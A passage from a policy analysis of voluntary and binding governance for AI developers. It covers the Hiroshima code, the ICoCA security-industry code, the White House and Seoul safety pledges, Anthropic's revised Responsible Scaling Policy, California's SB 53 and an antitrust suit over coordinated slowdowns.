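A similar claim against an AI developer might face the same difficulty. A judge could use the Principles to find that the developer must take care to prevent loss of control. But to order anything specific, such as a particular test or a halt to training, the judge would need a technical standard from another source, and experts disagree more about AI safety than about global emissions.

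### Two treaties and how they treat companies

In June 2014, the UN Human Rights Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start work on a binding treaty on business and human rights, which states are still negotiating. The United States and the Council's EU members voted against, and China voted in favour. Recent drafts would oblige states to regulate companies, so the treaty would still do little about a developer whose home state did not join.

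Twelve years later, states have not adopted a treaty text. Sixty-three states took part in the eleventh session in October 2025, which CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) called a significant advance. CIDSE is a network of Catholic development charities that supports the treaty, so its assessment calls for some caution. However, ISHR's *Transnational corporations treaty must prioritise people and planet over corporate interests* notes that organisers cancelled a preparatory meeting that year for lack of money. Before the twelfth session, scheduled for October 2026, CIDSE was still asking for a clear timeline. NOVA BHRE's *A Binding Treaty on Business and Human Rights* argues that the EU's retreat makes the treaty more important. The retreat may also make the treaty harder to agree, because European governments are unlikely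 to accept international duties that they have just removed at home.

States did agree on the Council of Europe's AI convention, partly by leaving the treatment of companies open. For companies not acting on behalf of a public authority, each state must "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the convention's purpose and file a declaration explaining how (Council of the EU, 2024). A state can apply the convention's full principles to private developers or choose "other appropriate measures", and it has wide freedom to decide what is appropriate.

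The EU ratified the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Ratification adds little to the obligations of companies in Europe, because the EU chose to implement the convention only through its AI Act and other existing law. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

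### Did soft law prepare binding law or weaken it?

On the favourable reading, voluntary norms helped binding law develop. Legislators in Paris and Brussels did not have to invent a concept of due diligence or persuade companies that it was feasible. They also had evidence from the voluntary period that voluntary action was insufficient, such as the low rates of due diligence in the Commission's 2020 survey. The Dutch judges needed an outside statement of what society expects from companies, and the Principles supplied one.

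Critics see the same years as lost time. Eighteen years will have passed between the UN's endorsement of the Principles and the day the EU directive first binds a company. The resulting law is also mostly about procedure. Under the 2026 amendment, a company that took appropriate steps but missed an abuse has complied and faces no penalty. That approach comes directly from the idea of due diligence, and a legislature starting afresh might have made companies liable for the harm itself, as Parliament wanted in 2021.

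The favourable reading explains the content of these laws better, but the critics are right about the emphasis on process. The claim that soft law delayed binding rules is harder to support, because the binding alternatives had already failed before 2011 and the UN treaty has made little progress since. Soft law is also not to blame for the cuts of 2025 and 2026. Governments and companies made the directive narrower than the Principles, most obviously by leaving out what customers do with a product. For AI developers, that omission excludes much of the harm they are most likely to be involved in.

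## Two codes steered by governments and international bodies: private security firms and the G7 Hiroshima code for AI

Two codes of conduct came about through orchestration, in which governments or international bodies steer companies through another organisation. The first, from 2010, covers private security companies. Some contracts to guard American embassies are open only to members of the association that oversees this code. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed the second, the Hiroshima code for AI developers, in 2023. Developers write their own reports on how they follow it, and nobody checks whether the reports are true.

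### How orchestration works

In orchestration, an orchestrator, often a government or a UN agency, enlists an intermediary to influence the targets, which in these two cases are companies. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015), in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, stress that the intermediary takes part voluntarily. In ordinary delegation, a government appoints an agent, pays it and can dismiss it. An orchestrator lacks that power, so it looks for an organisation that already shares its aims and influences it by offering or withholding support. The same scholars classify the alternatives in *Orchestration* (2015), the opening chapter of their book *International Organizations as Orchestrators*.

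| | With power to compel | Without power to compel |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on companies directly | Hierarchy, such as a safety law | Collaboration, such as talks with an industry |
| Acting through another organisation | Delegation, such as an appointed inspector | Orchestration |

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) spent several years urging companies to publish sustainability reports, with limited results, before it turned to orchestration. *Orchestrating Global Solution Networks* (Abbott and Hale, 2014) describes how UNEP and two American non-profits convened the people who formed the Global Reporting Initiative, a separate organisation that writes a reporting standard. UNEP gave the new organisation administrative help and persuaded the Dutch government to host its office. The UN endorsed the initiative and gave it some publicity by holding the launch at the General Assembly. By 2014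 more than 1,800 companies used the standard.

Most orchestrators have little money, so they offer technical help more often than funding. The World Bank, for example, got oil companies to commit to phasing out gas flaring partly by showing them how to capture and sell the gas.

Abbott and Snidal, in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, distinguish "directive" orchestration, which applies more pressure by drawing on the authority of states, from "facilitative" orchestration, which relies on help and encouragement. They thought governments and international bodies did too little of both. Abbott and Hale later found orchestration behind only 53 of 223 international networks. Six organisations, including the US and UK governments, were involved in 42 of those 53.

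According to Abbott and Hale, an orchestrator is more likely to succeed if companies accept its authority, it holds a central position in its field, it has something useful to offer, and its staff are used to working with outsiders. It also needs a willing and competent intermediary. Britain's energy and climate department did not meet several of these conditions in 2009, when it created a quality label for carbon offsets. The label excluded some of the market's dominant private standards, and traders doubted that the people running it understood the business. The scheme closed in 2011. A government that wants to judge AI models faces the same danger, because the companies hold so much of the expertise.

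Abbott and colleagues add two conditions that count against orchestration for catastrophic risks. Governments tend to want firm control over goals they consider vital, and volunteers are reluctant to take on tasks that could seriously harm their interests. But orchestration needs less formal approval, which is an advantage that matters for AI. Abbott and colleagues cite the difficulty American presidents have in getting treaties through the Senate. They argue that where nothing stronger is available, orchestration should be compared with no governance at all, and that even fairly ineffective orchestration may then be the best choice.

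### A document for states and a code for companies

Switzerland and the Red Cross led the work on the Montreux Document of 2008. According to the US Congress's audit office, the document was a response to the worldwide growth in the use of private security companies (GAO, 2021). It is for states and is not binding. It restates the duties international law already places on states that hire these companies, host their operations or are home to them, and it recommends good practices. The market kept growing. In Afghanistan, the number of armed security contractors working for the Pentagon rose from about 3,100 in 2009 to a peak of about 16,400 in 2010.

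Companies needed a text of their own, and in 2010 they began signing the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which governments, companies and campaign groups had developed together. In 2013 the three groups set up the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva to oversee the code. Each group has four of the twelve board seats. The two texts complement each other well because some of the states behind the first were also the industry's customers.

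According to ICoCA's annual report (2025), eight governments, 60 civil society organisations and 177 companies belonged to the association at the end of October 2025. Only 85 of the companies were certified, while 22 were "transitional" members and 70 were affiliates.

A company can become a transitional member once ICoCA has approved its written policies. The Ugandan company NEC Security Services reached this stage in August 2024, and ICoCA (2024) gave it until the end of 2026 to become certified. A full certificate lasts three years and names the countries it covers. SGA Security's certificate, which ICoCA (2025) renewed in October 2025, covers Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. It confirms that the company's "systems and policies" meet the code's standards. This is better evidence that the company has rules on the use of force than that its guards obey them.

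ICoCA relies on monitoring and a complaints process for evidence about companies' conduct, and its *Articles of Association* (2013) require both. It tracks companies remotely, requires them to report, visits some sites and gathers information from its civil society members.

In December 2024 ICoCA carried out what it calls its first field-based review, at Barrick's North Mara mine in Tanzania. UN human rights experts had alleged abuses at the mine, where a certified company held the security contract. ICoCA's reviewers spoke to guards, managers, police, campaign groups and local people, and found no credible evidence against the certified company. However, they had no remit to investigate the police, so the review could not settle whether abuses had happened there. ICoCA published a summary of its conclusions and gave the detailed report to the security company and Barrick.

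ICoCA received nine complaints against security companies in 2025. It turned away nine more because they concerned other kinds of business. It also counted seven active compliance concerns and expelled no members.

### Why security companies join

The US State Department gave companies a reason to seek certification, which costs money and invites scrutiny. In 2013 it announced that it expected to require bidders on its next worldwide contract for bodyguards and embassy guards to be ICoCA members, if enough of the industry joined, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *State Department to Incorporate International Code of Conduct into Worldwide Protective Services*. ICoCA describes certification or affiliation as mandatory for contractors in that programme. A State Department notice reproduced by SAM Daily (2020) extended the membership rule to subcontractors.

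Susan Benda, a US government lawyer who sat on ICoCA's board, explains in *Why does the United States actively support and participate in ICoCA?* that only members in good standing can bid to protect American missions in certain dangerous places. Those contracts make up a significant share of what the United States spends on guarding its missions. They also require companies to follow the code, which turns a voluntary norm into a contractual duty for anyone who wants the work. A company expelled from the association could lose a major customer.

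This is directive orchestration, and it probably explains much of the association's appeal to large contractors. Its effect on guards' behaviour is much less certain. There appears to be no independent study comparing certified companies with others, and ICoCA's own figures do not settle the question. A year without expulsions could mean that the threat of expulsion keeps companies compliant or that the association is reluctant to expel them. Nine complaints from an industry whose members work in 106 countries and territories may likewise reflect good conduct, or victims may never have heard of the procedure. ICoCA acknowledges that most victims of abuses linked to private security get neither justice nor adequate remedy.

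The association also depends heavily on a few governments. In 2024 it spent about 2 million Swiss francs and had at most ten full-time staff. Governments provided slightly more than half of its income. The American contribution fell from about 201,000 francs in 2023 to 108,000 in 2024, and the United States is not on the 2025 donor list, although it remains a member. ICoCA used more than half of its reserves to cover its 2024 deficit. In November 2025 its board discussed how to attract more governments and warned that growth would require more resources, according to its published minutes (ICoCA 2026). One of the board's four government seats was empty. Neither Russia nor China is a member, so the association has little influence over security companies that work mainly for those two governments.

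### The eleven actions of the Hiroshima code

The G7 launched its Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023, the year in which several AI companies also signed safety pledges at the White House. The resulting code is for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. It consists of eleven actions, which developers should carry out in proportion to the risks:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, using both internal and independent external tests.
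2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release.
3. Publish the capabilities, limits and suitable uses of every significant new system.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
6. Protect models, algorithms and data against intruders and insiders.
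7. Help people recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
8. Prioritise research on reducing risks to safety, security and society.
9. Prioritise systems that address major problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Support the development and use of international technical standards.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

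The fifth action comes close to requiring a frontier safety framework. The G7 also declared it unacceptable to develop or release systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. It set no threshold for "substantial", so each developer decides for itself when a model is too dangerous.

Under the G7 text, states "must" meet their human rights obligations, while private companies' activities "should" be in line with both older instruments, the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines. The reference to these instruments fills a gap, because none of the eleven actions provides a remedy for people harmed by an AI system. A developer that followed the whole text would need a complaints procedure as well as a testing programme.

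In 2024 the G7, under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD to work out how to monitor the code, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* describes how AI companies, academics and civil society groups helped design a reporting framework, which 20 organisations in ten countries tested. The framework opened in February 2025. Developers answer questions about the code's eleven actions, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

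According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. An organisation that commits to the code and completes the form gets its name and logo on an OECD web page. The OECD can remove organisations that miss the yearly deadline, give inaccurate information or act inconsistently with their reports. Since it does not investigate, it would normally have to learn of false claims from someone else.

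### Who has reported, and what the reports contain

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025 (OECD, *A milestone in international AI transparency*), and 25 organisations had reported by the end of that year. The OECD's list shows another 35 reports from January to the end of November 2026. Sixteen of the first 25 organisations had reported again. The other nine had not reported for more than a year, though their old reports were still online.

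| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 (to the end of November) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Apparently | Apparently |
| Amazon | Yes | No, despite a pledge in May |
| Mistral AI (France) | No | No, despite a pledge in May |
| Meta, SpaceXAI | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | No | No |

Four of the American companies in the table reported in both years, counting Google's apparent reports. Amazon reported only in 2025, and Meta and SpaceXAI have not reported. The Chinese developers' absence may not be entirely their own choice, because the framework is open only to certain jurisdictions.

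Many of the other participants, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, are far from the frontier. The OECD (2026) encouraged such participation in May, when it launched version 2.0 with simpler questions, a particular focus on small and medium-sized companies, and separate tracks for organisations that build models and those that only use them. The separate tracks should make the reports easier to compare. More than 50 organisations promised to report under the new version, which also covers AI agents and, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, aligns with the OECD's due diligence guidance for AI. But the number of participants is a poor measure of progress on catastrophic risk, because that progress depends on the few companies that could cause a catastrophe.

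Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed reports from 20 organisations for the OECD and called their insights preliminary. The Mexican university UDLAP's summary of the first round of reports is fairly critical. Most organisations described their risk management in general terms and gave few figures. Some wrote about a particular model and others about the whole company, and some marked questions as not applicable. These differences make it hard to tell whether one developer tests more thoroughly than another.

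The reports may still be useful as public commitments. The charity in the earlier example of a dangerous biological model could quote the developer's report in a complaint to a National Contact Point, but it would also need evidence that the developer had acted differently from what it reported.

### How the two codes compare

| | Security companies' code | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|
| Who steers | Switzerland, joined by other governments | The G7 |
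| Intermediary | An association that governments, companies and civil society run together | The OECD |
| Verification | Certification of systems and policies, company reports and some site visits | A check that the form is complete |
| Complaints from outsiders | ICoCA handles them | No procedure in the framework |
| Sanction | Expulsion, and with it exclusion from some US contracts | Removal from a web page |
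| State backing | Purchasing rules, grants and seats on the board | Endorsement and publicity |

The OECD, the intermediary under the Hiroshima code, does very little. It has the authority and central position that Abbott and Hale recommend, at least among Western governments, but the G7 has not equipped it to inspect anyone. It collects reports directly from companies, so the arrangement is closer to collaboration than to full orchestration. Civil society also has a weaker position than in ICoCA. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, ten organisations joined a "Partners' Community" around the process in October 2025, but only OECD staff check the reports.

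The G7 code's missing sanction would be easier to add than its missing inspections, because inspectors would need detailed standards that frontier AI still lacks. G7 governments buy AI systems and could refuse to buy from a developer without a current report. That would have less force than the State Department's rule, because a leading AI developer has so many other customers. If the reports remained unverified, the purchasing rule would mainly reward developers for writing good reports.

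### Proposals for private certifiers of AI

One proposal would use protection from lawsuits, instead of government contracts, to encourage developers to join. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that government authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for damages) over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. Civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply.

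Ball would regulate the company instead of the individual model. Legal definitions of a "frontier model" go out of date quickly, and some left out the first models trained to reason at length. Overseeing the whole company would also cover its research practices and the models it uses only internally. This matters for loss of control, which could begin before a model is released. The certifier could also act as a go-between when developers want to share safety findings but fear breaking competition law.

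Ball wants several certifiers to compete because nobody yet knows which methods work, and he doubts that a single government regulator could adapt fast enough. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, this arrangement would be closer to delegation than to orchestration, since the government could presumably withdraw a certifier's authorisation. That power would give the public more control over certifiers than it has over the Hiroshima reports.

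A more modest option is to extend the security companies' code. ICoCA plans to build its capacity to monitor technology companies that provide security services, and is considering revising the code to reflect new technology. Students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, working with the association, recommended that the code cover AI, drones and surveillance tools. They also wanted it to apply to technology companies that test weapons in conflict zones while supplying military aid. These changes could bring some military uses of AI under a code with site visits and a complaints procedure. They would not help when a member of the public uses a general-purpose model to design a virus.

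### Who would control the certifier?

Abbott and Hale warn that the companies an intermediary oversees must not come to dominate it. ICoCA's accounts suggest why this risk has been manageable in private security. Companies' dues and joining fees provided 39% of its income in 2024, but many firms contributed, and all those in the largest fee category together paid only about 6%, so no single company could threaten the association by leaving.

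A certifier of frontier AI would have only a handful of possible customers. If five developers shared its costs equally, refusing a certificate to one of them could cost it a fifth of its income. Competition could make this worse, because a developer could switch to a more lenient rival certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom". But a lax certificate could do more harm here than in an ordinary certification scheme, because it would also take away some victims' right to sue.

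The need for expertise also makes certifiers dependent on developers. *The Spectrum of International Institutions*, a later work by Abbott and Snidal, describes a "Governor's Dilemma", a trade-off between an intermediary's competence and the governor's control over it. The people best able to test a frontier model have often worked for a developer or hope to, and they need the developer's cooperation to get access to the model. A certifier that avoided such people would be more independent but might miss a model's dangers.

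Governments could reduce the financial pressure by assigning certifiers to developers, as some do with inspectors, and paying them from a common levy. Voluntary grants would be a poor substitute for a levy because they can fall quickly, as American support for ICoCA did. Governments could also reserve board seats for the public, as ICoCA does for civil society.

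## The White House and Seoul pledges by AI companies

The G7 left developers to decide whether to report on its Hiroshima code. Two other sets of commitments name the companies that made them. The White House obtained the first in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments announced the second at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Both deal directly with dangerous AI models, and in the Seoul text the companies promise not to build a model if its risks cannot be contained. Neither set includes penalties for companies that break their commitments.

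### What the companies signed

Seven companies signed at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, sort the eight commitments into three groups:

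- On product safety, companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their own models in search of dangers (red-teaming), including help with weapons and cyberattacks, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other.
- On security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws.
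- On public trust, they promised to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and use AI on major problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The commitments had no deadline, and the companies said they would keep to them until regulation on the same issues took effect.

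On 21 May 2024 the two governments hosting the Seoul summit named 16 companies that had agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. Their deadline was the next summit, in France in February 2025. These first signatories came from a wider range of countries than the White House group and included Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. By 7 February 2025 the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed 20 companies.

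In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in the policy archive AGORA, each company undertook to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would also explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in judging its models' risks. The signatories also affirmed nearly the whole White House list as current best practices.

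Later commitments were less demanding. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI systems and to test models in more languages and cultural settings, according to *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Indian developers, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. Neither commitment concerns catastrophic risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, complained that delegates had discussed loss of control over AI in the corridors but it "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was glad to see any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

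The same month, at the Munich Security Conference, 15 companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and Google Cloud formed the Trusted Tech Alliance. Business Standard's *Google, Jio, AWS, Microsoft, Nokia, and others form Trusted Tech Alliance* (2026) lists its five principles, one of which includes independent assessment. The principles are mainly meant to reassure customers who worry about buying technology from another country.

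### Did the White House signatories do what they promised?

Wang and colleagues split the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

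| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. (The paper prints 36.7% for Adobe, but its group averages only work if Adobe scored about 50%.)

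All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. They scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for all the dangers the commitment names. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92%, but half of them made no audio or image models and so passed these indicators easily.

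These scores measure disclosure. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company with excellent security might have good reasons not to disclose its measures. This only partly excuses low security scores, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to meet two of the three security indicators. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

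The study also cannot show that the pledge changed companies' behaviour. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The same selection problem weakens the favourable studies of the UN Global Compact.

### Did the Seoul signatories publish frameworks?

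It is easier to check whether a company has published a document by a given date. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the deadline that most of the original 16 had missed at least part of the promise, including Mistral, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six had published nothing, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written about AI that runs on its devices.

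A 60% success rate ten months after the deadline is poor for a promise to publish a document. The rate is better among the most capable American developers, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published by then.

The contents of the frameworks are a bigger problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Some frameworks had become weaker since their first version, without a clear explanation.

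Several of the gaps concern what the companies had promised at Seoul. The Seoul text requires thresholds that someone could check, yet every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most relied on words such as "severe" without defining them. The frameworks mostly addressed loss of control by describing research the companies hoped to do. Many used phrases like "may consider" about stopping development, and often left unclear who would decide. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

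The standard was demanding for such a young industry, and a company with a thin document may still test its models thoroughly. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most developers could therefore improve a lot just by doing what a competitor already did.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

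Anthropic scored highest in that assessment. Two months later, it removed the central promise from its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A later footnote weakened this requirement by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Many outsiders still understood the promise as unconditional, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

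Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main argument is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic also said that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that no single company could meet the strongest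 security standard, which was meant to stop the best-equipped state hackers.

Williams and Freund add a less obvious reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger a very costly pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and publish a risk report every three to six months. An outside review of a report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and if the public version leaves out a lot. Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations:

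- It has a clear lead in building such a model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All its relevant competitors can make that argument, and Anthropic does not yet match them.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause.

The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw a more general warning in the change, telling TIME that Anthropic believes it must go into "triage mode" because methods for controlling risk are falling behind the models (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

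Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept. They value the risk reports, which also cover some models the company uses only internally. They still worry that releasing a model with a report admitting high risk will provoke a much weaker reaction than breaking a promise to pause would have, and that other companies will weaken their own frameworks and use Anthropic as an excuse. They also think that a company that sees collective action as the core problem should push harder for regulation.

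The collective action problem, though real, was just as visible in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. The company says it had hoped that by the time the hardest safeguards became necessary, the world would see the danger and governments would help coordinate, but this did not happen. Its experience suggests that a company is most likely to keep a unilateral pledge while doing so costs little. Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost, and gave up the commitment before it had to introduce the more expensive levels.

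Under the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed, companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. But the text still contains a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds. One could argue either that Anthropic changed its approach or that it abandoned that promise, and the signatories gave no one the authority to decide.

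### The promises that became law

By the end of 2025, lawmakers in Europe and California had made safety frameworks a matter of law. This happened much faster than with due diligence, which took six years to get from the UN Guiding Principles to the French statute.

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. Mistral, which had not published the framework it promised at Seoul, would need to meet these duties if its models pose systemic risks.

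California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act also requires a framework, according to Anthropic.

The California law therefore lets the state enforce a company's own promises. But a company can reduce its exposure by promising less, and a framework full of "may consider" is very hard to violate. The fine is also small. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every 11 minutes. A public finding that a developer had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

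Companies can also put their legal duties and voluntary commitments in different documents. Anthropic handles its statutory duties partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so California could not necessarily enforce everything in the Responsible Scaling Policy. California law most clearly adopts the Seoul commitment to write and publish a framework. It has no equally clear counterpart to the commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be sufficiently reduced, because the state enforces whatever the company wrote about stopping.

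### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

If a pause by one company is pointless, all of them could pause together, but this is risky because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow its progress and strengthen safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

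The subscribers argue that when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would force them to, customers get less for their money. They trace the alleged agreement to a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that AI will become more dangerous if private deals between profit-seeking companies control how it is made safe.

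The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down. They also do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had anticipated the difficulty in his essay, where he asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them through a narrow antitrust waiver.

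The companies can reply that praising an essay in public is not the same as making a deal. But even a weak case can make company lawyers nervous about the next joint statement. The Seoul commitments carry relatively little antitrust risk because each company sets its own thresholds, but for the same reason they cannot solve the collective action problem. A shared threshold, with a shared promise to stop at it, would come much closer to solving that problem, but it would also look much more like the agreement the subscribers are suing over.

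In its new policy, Anthropic tries to take a middle position between the two. It promises to match competitors that have shown strong safeguards, which requires evidence about their conduct but no agreement with them. Under the plaintiffs' broad theory, though, even public promises that depend on what rivals do might be open to legal challenge.

A treaty would avoid most of this difficulty. If states agreed on a limit and each wrote it into national law, a developer that stopped at that limit would be obeying the law and would not need a deal with its competitors. Until then, a government waiver would allow joint pledges but would not require them.

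### The pledges beside the older instruments

The AI companies' pledges and the older instruments on responsible business have almost opposite strengths.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | UN Guiding Principles | OECD Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | US government and the companies | British and South Korean governments and the companies | John Ruggie, with UN endorsement | Adhering governments |
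| Who is covered | 16 signatories | 20 signatories | All companies | Multinationals operating in or from adhering countries |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, bias, privacy and others | Severe risks from frontier models | Harm to human rights | Human rights, environment, technology and others |
| Thresholds | None | Each company sets its own | None, but the most severe harms come first | None, but the most severe harms come first |
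| Role of affected people | Education about AI | Company explains their role, "if at all" | Company should consult them | Company should consult them |
| Complaint | None, apart from rewards for reporting flaws | None, apart from incentives for reporting flaws | Company's own procedure, and state channels | National Contact Point |
| Remedy | None | None | Expected where the company caused or contributed to harm | Expected on the same terms, but no office can order it |
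| Exit | No procedure | Company may change its approach if it explains why | None, since the responsibility does not depend on consent | None while the company is within scope |

The pledges could most usefully adopt the feature in the table's last row, a responsibility that applies whether or not a company has signed anything. In practice, a company that never signed the Seoul commitments, or that regrets signing, is free of them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI signed neither pledge, but they still have a responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles to prevent serious harm. Anthropic has the same responsibility, and it did not shrink when the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. A future pledge could state that it only spells out a duty the company already has, so that withdrawing would not appear to end that duty.

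The pledges could also give people and organizations harmed by AI models a way to complain. Under the White House text, a hacker who gets around a model's safeguards can earn a reward, but a hospital that loses patient records to an attack planned with the same model has no way to complain. Compensation would be quite practical for harm on that scale.

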